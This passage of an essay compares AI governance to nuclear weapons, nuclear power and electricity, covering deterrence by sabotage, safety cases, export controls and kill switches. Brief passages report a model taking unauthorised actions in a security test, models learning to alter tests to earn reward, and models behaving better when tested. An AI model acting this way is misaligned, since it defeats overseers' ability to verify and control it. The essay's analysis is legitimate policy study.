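Scholars have generally been more specific than this. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, reports and policy briefs that mentioned AI along with terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", then followed up reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on the nuclear case. She left out works that examined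 no nuclear history or theory, made no recommendations, or proposed extending existing treaties to particular military uses of AI.

These rules make sense for collecting lessons, but they favour authors who thought the comparison had some to offer. Several of the harshest critics wrote in magazines and newspapers, and Hatz mentions them separately. So the number 43 shows that there is a serious literature on the comparison, but it isn't evidence that most experts think the comparison is a good one.

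Hatz sorted the works by the problem they addressed. One group studied the early years of nuclear technology, including the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Another dealt with rivalry between great powers. Many authors wanted to design international institutions or agreements, often with the IAEA as a model or a warning. The last group, mostly recent and in Hatz's view quite optimistic, looked at how countries regulate nuclear power at home. She also noticed a shift from the scientists' warnings of the 1940s to the treaties and regulators of later decades.

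People who compare AI to nuclear technology have cited much the same similarities. Both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs and could transform society, both have peaceful and military uses, and both matter to the balance of power. Above all, both could do damage on a global scale. Some of these similarities are better reasons than others to expect AI to follow the nuclear path. Penicillin also came from a scientific breakthrough and transformed medicine, but governments didn't have to negotiate a treaty about it. The military advantage and the scale of possible harm are much better reasons, because they drove governments to build nuclear bombs and then to negotiate about them.

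### AI as a weapon

A warhead can sit unused in a silo for decades, so there is nothing to stop until somebody launches it. A government will hesitate to dismantle it while rivals keep theirs. If the weapon goes off over a city, nobody can undo the damage. People who think of AI this way therefore care mostly about containment and about giving those who already have the weapon reasons not to use it.

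The comparison is a good one if a country with much better AI could overpower its rivals, and if those rivals know this and will take great risks to avoid falling behind, even if AI does not physically resemble a bomb. Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of great powers learning to live with such a technology. Gibbons also lists harms that smaller groups might do with AI, including developing biological weapons and attacking infrastructure. AI also has a physical bottleneck. Klyman and Piliero, who on the whole reject the comparison, accept that advanced AI needs specialised chips much as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. They estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

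The main difficulty is that AI has no separate military form. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, and inspectors can check that it doesn't. Klyman and Piliero point out that the same AI system might help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent. They overstate the contrast a little by treating the extraction of plutonium from used fuel as having no peaceful purpose, since France does it to make more reactor fuel. But nobody has found a limit for AI that inspectors could measure as they measure enrichment.

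Partly for this reason, most of the scholars in Hatz's review avoid calling the whole competition in AI an arms race, and some prefer "technology race". Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the fears of an arms race with the uncertainty of a patent race. They found that spending on safety can increase the total risk, because competitors who feel safer may release less mature systems sooner. They also found that the race is especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched. Neither result depends on AI being a weapon in the ordinary sense.

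The weapon comparison can also lead to cooperation between rivals. During the Cold War, Americans shared with the Soviet Union some of their knowledge of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. Each side was safer if the other's weapons were under proper control. Klyman and Piliero report that Jason Matheny, a former White House security official, has said that rivals need to find "the permissive action link for AI". Hatz cites research by Jeffrey Ding that helps explain why this might be hard. Simple safety ideas are easy to share, but complex technologies require engineers to work closely together, and each side then risks giving away secrets.

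### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took the weapon comparison furthest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. Schmidt had already made the comparison at a security conference in Aspen in July 2022, where he said that the United States and China had nothing like the understandings that once kept nuclear tests from surprising the other side.

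*Superintelligence Strategy* models Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, on mutual assured destruction. In that Cold War situation, neither side gained by striking first, because each could still ruin the other after suffering a surprise attack.

If one country starts a project that might give it superintelligence first, its rivals have two reasons to be afraid. The country might be able to dominate them if the project succeeds, and everyone might suffer if it loses control of the system. The rivals will therefore try to disable the project. They could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and fire missiles at the buildings as a last resort. A government that expects this has little reason to race for dominance.

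Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this already described the position of the AI powers, and wanted governments to make it more stable. For example, governments could agree on the steps of escalation, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a general war. They could also build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The other two parts of the strategy were to make the United States more competitive in AI and to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

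MAIM is modelled on nuclear deterrence, but it requires AI projects to be easy to destroy, whereas nuclear deterrence is stable because warheads, especially those on submarines, are hard to destroy. In this respect, MAIM is closer to the popular image of electricity as something with an off switch, except that an enemy can use the switch. This works only until the developers have finished training a model and copied the weights somewhere else, because destroying the data centre then no longer eliminates the model.

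Other scholars have drawn nearly the opposite advice from the same nuclear history. Baum and colleagues, whom Hatz also discusses, suggested that countries could deter attacks on their essential AI infrastructure by credibly threatening to retaliate. They wanted rival AI powers to coexist with their data centres protected, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted the data centres to stay vulnerable.

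The main objection to MAIM is that a government may not know when to act. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that a government can hardly fail to notice, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first, based on what it thinks its rival is about to achieve. Progress in AI may come from a better training method that only a few people know about and no satellite can photograph. A government that acts too early may start a war over a project that would have failed anyway, and one that waits for certainty may act too late. The threat is also a poor deterrent if neither side knows what would provoke the other.

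Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have defended the proposal. They replied that the largest projects are hard to hide, since they need enormous buildings and thousands of employees, some of whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit or hack. They also argued that deterrence has never required perfect information or exact red lines, as the Cold War was full of ambiguity too. A government only has to believe that a bid for dominance would probably provoke sabotage. They thought the alternatives were worse, because an unrestrained race would be more dangerous and a treaty would need some means of enforcement.

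The reply is fairly convincing for a project the size of a small town. It is much weaker if researchers learn to make large advances with modest computing power, or if a government that fears sabotage spreads its work over many ordinary-looking sites. The Cold War offers limited reassurance too, since its ambiguities nearly caused a nuclear war several times. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a missile strike on a data centre could lead to the kind of war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

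### Good uses, bad uses and by-products

Most AI systems are commercial products, and governments do not use military threats to deter companies. In an April 2021 blog post, Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, used nuclear power to explain the implications of a technology having many good uses. She accepted that calling AI the new electricity was "kind of true", but she was tired of people who thought that projects to use AI for good would solve the problem of regulating it.

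Bryson's first point was that good uses do not cancel bad ones. She asked readers to imagine that nuclear power stations were perfectly safe and produced no waste. Governments would still have to regulate nuclear weapons and do all they could to avoid nuclear war, however much clean electricity the stations supplied. Similarly, a medical AI that saves lives does nothing to protect people from a government that uses AI to make political opposition impossible.

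Bryson's argument is a good reply to anyone who concludes that AI needs no regulation because its benefits outweigh its harms. Some harms can be worth preventing even when the benefits are greater. But good and bad uses are easier to separate in her nuclear example than in AI. Governments can ban bombs and keep power stations, whereas a rule that stops an AI model from helping poisoners may also stop it from helping some toxicologists. So her argument shows that there should be rules for AI, but not how many beneficial uses those rules would prevent.

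Her second point was that even good uses can have hazardous by-products, such as the radioactive waste from nuclear power. Bryson worried that AI systems for entertainment, education and security also make it possible to work out who is likely to vote for whom, join a militia, found an opposition party or expose wrongdoing. She admitted that many regimes have jailed or killed their opponents without any help from AI. Still, a company can build this capability with no bad intentions and leave it for a later owner or government to use. If somebody keeps the data, the danger can outlast the service, as nuclear waste outlasts the power plant, though people can at least delete data if they know where all the copies are.

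### AI as a hazardous industry

The comparison is less dramatic for nuclear power, where the everyday concerns are by-products and accidents. A country can use nuclear power for decades, license each plant, close the bad ones and eventually give the technology up. Operators can halt a reactor's chain reaction, but they must keep cooling the fuel afterwards. The serious problem is repair, because people may be unable to return home for many years after a major accident. Regulators therefore try to prevent accidents rather than rely on learning from them.

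The comparison to nuclear power fits today's AI industry better than the comparison to nuclear weapons does. Companies sell a useful service to the public, serious accidents may be rare, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the service. A company that spends heavily on preventing a rare disaster may lose customers to one that doesn't, so competition alone will not produce enough safety. Regulators have dealt with these problems in nuclear power since the 1950s.

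In 2024, Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed adapting the central principle of nuclear safety regulation to AI. Their approach, which they call affirmative safety, would require the developer of a high-risk AI system to provide convincing evidence, before going ahead, that its activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. This reverses the normal rule, under which a company may sell a product unless somebody shows that it is dangerous.

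Nuclear engineers make such a case by working through the ways an accident could happen. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years, its backup generators then fail one time in 500, and the operators then fail to cool the fuel by other means one time in 50. Multiplying these gives two chances in a million each year that this chain of events will damage the reactor's core. The engineers do the same for every other chain they can think of, add up the results, and compare the total with a limit. In the United States, the usual benchmark for core damage is one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year.

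Multiplying the failure probabilities understates the risk if one cause can defeat several protections. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. Engineers who had treated the two losses as unrelated would have badly underestimated the danger. So even in nuclear power, the accuracy of the final number depends on how completely people have listed what might go wrong.

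Wasil, Clymer and colleagues suggested that an AI developer could offer evidence about how a model behaves in tests, what happens inside it, and how the company trained it. They also wanted evidence about the company, including whether it could protect the model from theft and respond to an emergency. A regulator might, for instance, set a limit on the chance that a model gives decisive help to someone making a biological weapon. The developer would then have to estimate how many people might try, how often they would get past the safeguards, and how much the model's help would matter.

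Nobody has good figures for how likely most AI failures are, so an exact probability would probably be spurious, at least for now. Nuclear engineers know how often pumps fail because they have run thousands of them for decades. A new AI model has no such record, and people who want to misuse it will search for weaknesses the tests missed. A model may also behave better in tests than in ordinary use if it can tell the two apart.

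Supporters can fairly answer that this is a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. Under affirmative safety, the public does not bear the risk when a company cannot say whether its model is safe enough. The rule might block some harmless models along with the dangerous ones. It makes most sense where a mistake would be permanent. A developer can withdraw a hosted model if the safety case turns out to be wrong, as a nuclear regulator can suspend a plant's licence. Because open weights cannot be withdrawn once released, it would be reasonable to ask for stronger proof before their release.

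Other papers in Hatz's review drew on more ordinary parts of nuclear regulation. Several proposed a single body to oversee a system through development, testing and deployment. Stein and colleagues wanted private auditors to check a company's management and security, and public officials to evaluate the models most critical to safety. Ortega wanted developers to decide in advance which events they would have to report, since a company that decides after an embarrassing accident may be tempted to leave it out. Trout looked at nuclear liability law, which usually makes the plant's operator responsible, limits how much it has to pay and requires insurance or a government guarantee. The government guarantee is much like the "insurer of last resort" that Altman once expected the state to become for AI.

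### AI as a discovery that cannot be taken back

Buffett's genie comparison is about knowledge. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within seven years the United States had tested a bomb. During those years, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their work on fission secret. Katja Grace, whose work Hatz reviewed, judged his success limited or ambiguous at best, although he did make physicists more aware of what their research could lead to.

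Toby Ord drew a practical conclusion from the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies infiltrated despite its extraordinary security. If AI companies plan to postpone most of their safety work until they are about to build a very powerful system, they are assuming they will have a comfortable lead then. Ord thought the key ideas would leak even under wartime security, so rivals would be close behind and the companies would have very little time left. This is a good reason to do safety research early, whatever one thinks of the rest of the comparison.

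OpenAI's founders gave the fullest argument that AI is in the same position. They wrote in 2023 that preventing the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, more and more groups are trying, and it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". They thought prevention would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail, so they concluded that "we have to get it right".

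The falling cost is a strong point, because a ban that is easy to enforce against a few rich companies becomes harder to enforce as more people can afford to break it. Other parts of the argument are suspiciously convenient for a company that wants to build the technology. The number of competitors is rising partly because OpenAI showed them that there was a market. It is also odd to call a worldwide halt nearly impossible to enforce while proposing an international inspectorate with power over every large project. If inspectors could find such projects and restrict their deployment, they would already be doing much of what a halt requires. The founders could reply that companies would cooperate with an agency that let them continue but hide from one that tried to stop them. That is plausible, but it would mean a halt is hard to enforce because companies and governments are unwilling, which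 has little to do with the knowledge already being public.

Nuclear history also shows that a technology need not spread everywhere, or be impossible to give up, just because the knowledge behind it survives. The basic physics of the bomb has been public for about eighty years, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Knowing how to build a bomb doesn't oblige anybody to build one, and fissile material is so hard to make that most of those who might want a bomb can't build it. A country can also close its last reactor while its universities keep teaching nuclear physics.

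The image of a genie that can't be put back in its bottle may fit AI better than it fit the bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only suitable computers to run it, while someone who steals the complete design of a warhead still needs uranium or plutonium and a factory to shape it. Sastry and colleagues want to control AI through its chips, much as governments control uranium. They concede that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel, as Hatz reports, and that it could undermine controls on hardware.

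## The case that neither comparison fits

Several writers reject both the electrical and the nuclear comparison, or at least the policies that people derive from them. They think AI has too many uses, and improves too gradually, for governments to treat it like nuclear weapons. Some add that AI systems now do too much by themselves to count as a utility. These writers disagree about what should replace the two comparisons, but most want governments to concentrate on how people use AI, and few expect anyone to keep it from a determined rival for long.

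### What a first bomb changes

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology make the argument about gradual improvement. They call the strategic value of nuclear weapons binary because a country either has them or doesn't, and even one old, crude bomb changes how every other government treats its owner. That is why Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, before Iran had a weapon. Horowitz and Kahn group AI with aircraft carriers, machine guns and electricity, whose value is continuous because it depends on their quality and quantity.

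A shortage of key materials limits nuclear weapons and AI differently. A bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, so a country with half that amount cannot build one. If a country gets only half the AI chips it wanted, it can still train a smaller model, or train the same one more slowly.

A related difference, according to Klyman and Piliero, is that the advantages of AI don't plateau. Once a country can destroy its enemy's cities even after a surprise attack, another thousand warheads add very little. Improving AI, by contrast, might keep adding to a country's advantage indefinitely. If so, the AI race may be harder to end than the nuclear one, because governments would always have a reason to continue it.

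The contrast is slightly overstated, though. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, had a tiny yield, and the country became much more threatening to the United States about a decade later, when it tested missiles that could cross the Pacific. Gradual progress in AI can also have sudden effects. Suppose an attack requires ten difficult steps, and a model can guide an amateur through nine of them, so the amateur still can't carry it out. A slightly better model that manages the tenth step could make the attack possible, even though it scores barely higher on most tests.

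Horowitz and Kahn allow for one large exception. Superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, and AI would then have the all-or-nothing value of a first nuclear bomb. They call this idea "ambiguous and unproven", but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang designed their strategy of deterrence by sabotage for this situation. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about whether it will happen, and they could agree completely about today's AI.

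### What follows for denial

Governments try to deny nuclear weapons to others through what Horowitz and Kahn describe as an export cartel. Its members sell nuclear material to countries that want power stations and refuse countries that want bombs. Such a cartel works only if its members control something nobody can get without them.

AI chips come closest to being something governments could control, because one company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones and depends on machines from one company in the Netherlands. AI Frontiers gives several reasons to doubt that controlling chips is enough. Smugglers have already moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China. A ban also gives Chinese companies a strong incentive to develop replacements, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. Open-weight models slightly behind the best may be good enough for most businesses,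 criminals and armies, in which case restricting the leading companies would not prevent the uses that governments care about.

Horowitz and Kahn therefore think export controls give a government time, and that it should decide in advance how to use it. A policy of denying a country its first bomb has failed once the country has one, though the delay may have been worthwhile. When each additional chip adds value, a leaky policy can keep working, since a rival that gets a tenth of the chips it wants is worse off than one that gets them all. So the argument is a good one against promising permanent denial, but it doesn't rule out export controls.

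Supporters of non-proliferation for AI may not want to deny the technology to great powers. Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that this part of his strategy "is not about restricting access to other superpowers", which he thought would be harder, and that the United States might coordinate with China. His concern is terrorists, and the point about continuous value applies much less to them, because a terrorist group needs only a model good enough for one attack and doesn't have to keep up with anyone.

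Horowitz and Kahn recommend building on institutions that already manage widely available technologies instead of creating an "IAEA for AI". Their examples include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA is a surprising choice for critics of the nuclear approach, because it makes companies show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. That requirement is close to the affirmative safety that Wasil, Clymer and colleagues took from nuclear regulation, so someone who rejects the nuclear comparison can still end up with rules about as strict.

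### AI as industrialisation

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let it use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The designation threatened to bar military contractors from using the models in their work for the Pentagon.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Gruber (2026), thought Anthropic should have seen this coming because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons, the American government would have had every reason to destroy it. In his view, either Anthropic left the final decisions about its models to Congress and the president, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

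In The Ringer's *Anthropic Thinks AI Might Destroy the Economy. It's Building It Anyway* (2026), an interviewer asked Anthropic's Jack Clark why private firms should be allowed to build AI for profit if it is just like nuclear weapons. Clark answered that AI "is fundamentally like everything". He compared it to a factory that makes cars, micro-scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at once, and said society had to decide how to govern such factories and which uses were appropriate.

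The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a much fuller answer in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), an essay he read aloud on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A nuclear bomb does one thing, he argued, whereas AI is "more like the process of industrialization itself". Industrialisation eventually produced chemical weapons, aerial bombardment and the nuclear bomb. By Thompson's reasoning, governments would have been entitled to requisition any factory they liked. Free societies instead banned or regulated particular weapons. Patel likewise wants laws against destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, that would be crimes if a person did them without AI.

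Distrust of government is a large part of Patel's case. Anthropic has suggested that the most advanced AI may need something closer to nuclear or financial regulation. Patel thinks terms such as "catastrophic risk" are so vague that a future leader could use them against any model that criticised the government's tariffs or refused to help with surveillance. He estimates that AI could process the footage from all 100 million security cameras in the United States for about $30 billion, and that the cost will fall tenfold each year. A company's refusal to help would only delay such surveillance, because he expects open-weight models to match today's best models within about a year. So he also wants laws that limit what the government may do with AI.

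The worry about surveillance is serious, but Patel's history leaves out a good deal. Britain appointed factory inspectors in 1833, and the United States was inspecting steamboat boilers by the middle of the century. A boiler can explode whatever the boat is carrying, so a law about uses would not have helped. Even the ban on chemical weapons goes beyond uses. International inspectors visit civilian chemical plants because some ordinary industrial chemicals are also ingredients of nerve agents. Laws against harmful uses work best when the police can catch the offender and the threat of punishment deters the next one. They are much weaker against attackers willing to die and against accidents.

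Governments have options between controlling all of AI and waiting for someone to misuse it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that statutes cover large AI developers as companies, regardless of which models they make or how customers use them. In June 2026, Amodei published an essay on AI policy along with a legislative proposal from Anthropic for testing the most capable models. Such testing is much like inspecting a boiler. Clark's image of the factory also supports a middle option, since he wanted to govern the factories as well as what people do with their products.

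Patel also agrees that if only one company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead were insurmountable, it should not be in private hands. He says his real disagreement with people such as Thompson is over whether that will happen, because he expects many companies to stay competitive. His case for regulating only how AI is used therefore depends on the same forecast as Horowitz and Kahn's case against non-proliferation, and both would need rethinking if one developer pulled far ahead.

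### Who builds it

Klyman and Piliero think AI resembles the bomb in some important ways, including catastrophic risk, rivalry between great powers and the need for scarce physical inputs, but they consider the differences more significant. One of the largest is who builds the technology. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments two. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, by contrast, the American government owned all the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it.

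A government could order its own factories to make fewer warheads, but to limit AI it has to compel companies that make money by spreading it. These companies have a strong incentive to look for loopholes. Klyman and Piliero accuse Nvidia of repeatedly getting round American export controls.

But governments can still be powerful when private companies develop AI. Patel points out that the US government controls permits for the power stations that new data centres need, enforces competition law, and has large contracts with the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. He complained that the government had far more leverage than people had realised. The figure of 51 to two is evidence about who makes AI models, but much weaker evidence about who would win a confrontation.

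Klyman and Piliero also emphasise that AI, unlike nuclear technology, is digital. Intelligence agencies have a good chance of noticing when a country sends reactors, centrifuges or scientists abroad, but someone can copy a model without moving anything the agencies could watch. Users can also cheaply remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on their own examples.

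Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should try to constrain behaviour where they can't contain a capability. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their countries would not steal intellectual property by hacking, though both kept the ability to do it. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations. They also like the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea. It restricts dangerous manoeuvres rather than types of ship, so it has not gone out of date as navies have changed. Countries could adapt its warning system to tell each other about AI accidents or the start of a very large training run.

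Within a few years, American officials accused China of breaking the hacking promise. The naval agreement has lasted better, probably in part because a captain can see when another ship comes too close, whereas the target of an influence campaign may never learn who ran it. The Outer Space Treaty, which Klyman and Piliero also recommend, deals more directly with private firms. It makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space, which gives governments a reason to supervise them. A similar rule could work for the developer of a hosted model, but it would be harder to apply when someone in another country has downloaded an open-weight model and altered it.

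Another objection to the bomb comparison concerns how quickly harm would come. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, argues that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison, meaning the cooling and crop failures that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sunlight. This is still a nuclear comparison, but it implies damage that spreads through food and trade rather than a single blast.

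### Where electricity fails

AI differs from electricity because it can pursue a task. When a fault overloads a circuit, the fuse melts and the current stops. The fuse can be simple because nothing in the circuit will look for a way around it. An AI agent that can't open a file may try a different program, look for another copy or ask someone for the password, because its developers trained it to complete tasks despite obstacles. Users usually want this, but it can go wrong, as it did when Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British security test.

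Engineers can also predict what electricity will do better than AI developers can predict what a model will do. An electrician who knows the voltage and the resistance can calculate the current before connecting anything. Developers choose the training examples and what to reward, but nobody can fully work out from the resulting weights how the model will behave. For example, developers might reward a model whenever a program passes its tests, hoping the model will learn to write working programs. But it may also learn to alter the tests, since that earns the same reward, and developers have to watch what it does to find out whether it has.

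Neither difference applies equally to all AI. A system that transcribes speech or sorts photographs doesn't pursue goals over time, and for most purposes its owner can treat it as an appliance. The comparison with electricity becomes less reliable as people give AI systems longer tasks and access to more accounts. That is also when people most want to know whether they can stop these systems.

### AI as an actor in society

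Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go much further and argue that some AI systems are no longer best understood as technology. They describe an "analogy trap", in which lawmakers treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure because they already have laws for those. Treating AI like electricity or steam power, for example, leads to rules that depend on where people use it. They blame this thinking for the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act, and say that regulators then act late and overlook the power that builds up earlier, when companies design the systems. This criticism is partly unfair to the Act, which also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models and stricter ones on the developers of the most powerful.

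Parra-Orlandoni and her colleagues instead propose treating AI as a fourth actor alongside people, the state and enterprises. Under their practical test, something is an actor if others have to arrange their behaviour around its operations, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass it. A bank's fraud-detection system passes when it freezes a customer's account and the staff go along with it. A market fails because it has no clear boundary and makes no particular decision that anyone could trace back to it. Courts treat companies as actors without supposing that they have minds, and Parra-Orlandoni and her colleagues think AI deserves similar treatment for similar reasons. They do not claim that AI is conscious or should have legal rights.

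They recommend checks and balances like those that constitutions place on governments. Several overlapping authorities would oversee AI, auditors would examine the systems, and people could contest the systems' decisions. They think this matters particularly because AI's authority comes from the institutions that use it. A minister who makes a bad decision can explain it, apologise or resign, but an algorithm can't do any of these, so someone else has to answer for its decisions.

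The paper's test is probably too broad. Drivers arrange their behaviour around traffic lights, treat a red light as a decision and cannot easily override it, but we don't need a theory of traffic lights as a fourth power in society. One of the paper's own examples has the same problem. In 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the British government used an algorithm to set A-level grades, which decide university places. It marked down many pupils at disadvantaged schools because of how earlier pupils there had done. But the algorithm was a fairly simple statistical formula, with nothing like the autonomy of an AI agent.

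After a public outcry, the government dropped the algorithm within days and used teachers' assessments instead, which it could do because the teachers had already made them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues contrast AI with institutions that can repair their own mistakes, but here the government could still undo what the algorithm had done. A British system for detecting welfare fraud flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims, but the government paused only parts of it and kept the underlying approach. In both cases the outcome depended on officials and the alternatives they had, so calling the algorithm an actor explains little.

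The idea is more useful for agents that negotiate, buy things or run other software for long periods without supervision. Even then, a company could use it to shift blame onto its product. The paper's comparison with companies suggests that the people who deploy an AI system should remain liable until the system can own property and pay damages, as a company can.

Parra-Orlandoni and her colleagues do not entirely avoid analogy either. Their alternative, which they name after a gorilla, compares AI to companies and governments instead of electricity.

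### What a poor match is still good for

Hatz thinks the nuclear comparison is worth keeping even if it doesn't fit well. In the 43 works she reviewed, researchers used it for three purposes, none of which requires AI to resemble nuclear technology closely.

One use of such comparisons is to supply concepts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang used concepts from deterrence theory to describe how rivals might sabotage each other's AI projects. Their critics can use the same concepts to explain precisely how a data centre differs from a missile submarine.

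The nuclear comparison can also show what will not work. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They expect AI proposals that lock in one country's lead to meet the same response. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes warnings for AI from arms control and begins in early 1963, when the gap between the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to how many inspections to allow each year. The two governments could not agree on a number and settled for a treaty that left underground testing legal.

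The third purpose is to widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss. In 1946 an official American report proposed that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear activities, and serious politicians considered it. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea for AI. Someone who proposes international control of the largest computing centres can at least point out that governments have considered something equally drastic.

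Hatz makes a good case that the comparison is useful, but most of that case does not help predict whether AI is reversible. Concepts such as deterrence help us ask questions, but the answers have to come from facts about AI. A bold precedent shows that people once took an idea seriously, but it is no evidence that the idea would work, and the 1946 plan failed.

A warning that something will not work is a prediction, and it applies to AI when the cause of the earlier failure is still present. The Baruch Plan failed largely because rival governments did not trust each other, which had little to do with uranium. It is therefore reasonable to expect similar trouble for an agreement to contain AI that leaves one country permanently ahead. The plan's failure does not help predict whether an operator can stop an AI agent or whether a hospital could go back to working without AI, because those questions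 do not depend on distrust between governments.

Even the political lessons come from a single history. According to Hatz's review, Zaidi and Dafoe warn about drawing conclusions from one case, and Ord notes that nobody can rerun the past to see what would have happened otherwise. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but historians cannot easily tell how much this is due to treaties and how much to the difficulty of making fissile material. The record is encouraging for an agreement on AI if treaties were the main reason, but much less so if the difficulty of making the material was, because copying an AI model requires nothing comparable to an enrichment plant.

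## Can a running system be switched off?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of several AI companies then backed a call to slow down. AI runs on electricity, so an obvious response to the danger is to unplug it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, thinks this is possible at a single site. "You literally unplug a cable," Hall quotes him as saying in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. A company that controls the servers a model runs on can cut their power or their network connection.

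Vermeer thought that doing this on a global scale would be almost impossible. Other experts Hall interviewed doubted that the image of a switch helps much. Mark Nitzberg, who runs an AI research centre at Berkeley, said a factory has one big switch for all its machines, but such a switch is still more of an aspiration for AI. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, found it "reductive" to talk about a single switch for so many connected technologies. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School said companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making one work.

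Vermeer and Kahana could both be right, because Vermeer was describing how to cut the power and Kahana was asking whether anyone would be ready to do it. Being able to unplug the computer is a good answer to people who imagine that a program can run without one, but it gives much less assurance that somebody will unplug it in time.

### The breaker and the reactor

A household circuit breaker contains a strip of two metals and an electromagnet. If the current is somewhat too high, the strip heats up, bends and releases a spring, which pulls two contacts apart. A short circuit produces a far larger current, and the electromagnet then releases the spring within a few hundredths of a second. The lamps on that circuit go dark because they store no energy.

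A circuit breaker can cut the power while the homeowner is asleep. It measures the current, an engineer has already decided how much is too much, and nobody has to give permission. For AI, the hard parts are deciding what counts as dangerous and detecting it, which people usually leave out when they imagine an off switch. A single number separates a dangerous current from a safe one, but an AI agent that steals a file may use much the same commands and electricity as one that copies a file for its owner.

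Nuclear reactors have a good off switch too. Operators or automatic systems insert control rods made of a material, such as boron, that absorbs neutrons. This leaves too few neutrons to keep splitting nuclei, so the chain reaction dies away within seconds. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so they fall in if the power fails.

But the fuel stays hot. Each nucleus that splits leaves behind smaller nuclei, most of them radioactive, and these go on releasing heat as they decay. Control rods have no effect on this. Engineers estimate the heat with an approximation that goes back to work by the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner in the 1940s:

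P/P0 = 0.0622 [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

P is the decay heat, P0 is the reactor's full thermal power, t is the number of seconds since shutdown, and T is the number of seconds the reactor ran beforehand. The subtracted term is there because a reactor that has run only briefly has built up fewer long-lived radioactive products.

A reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts (MW) can generate about 1,000 MW of electricity. If it has run for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, then an hour after shutdown t is 3,600, the first term is 0.194 and the second is 0.032. Multiplying the difference, about 0.162, by 0.0622 gives about 1 percent of full power, or 30 MW. The same formula gives about 180 MW after one second, 13 MW after a day and 4 MW after a month. It is a rough fit, and least reliable in the first few seconds, but it shows that the heat drops quickly at first and then very slowly.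 Even the 13 MW left after a day could boil away about five litres of cold water every second.

At Fukushima in March 2011, the three reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. About fifty minutes later, a tsunami flooded the backup generators. By then the smallest reactor, Unit 1, was probably producing about 15 MW of decay heat, roughly 1 percent of its full power. The water around the fuel boiled off, and no pumps were working to replace it. The fuel's metal casing overheated and reacted with the steam to make hydrogen, which blew the top off the reactor building the next day. All three cores melted. The instruments had also lost power, which is partly why managers had believed for hours that an emergency cooling system at Unit 1 was running when it had mostly stopped.

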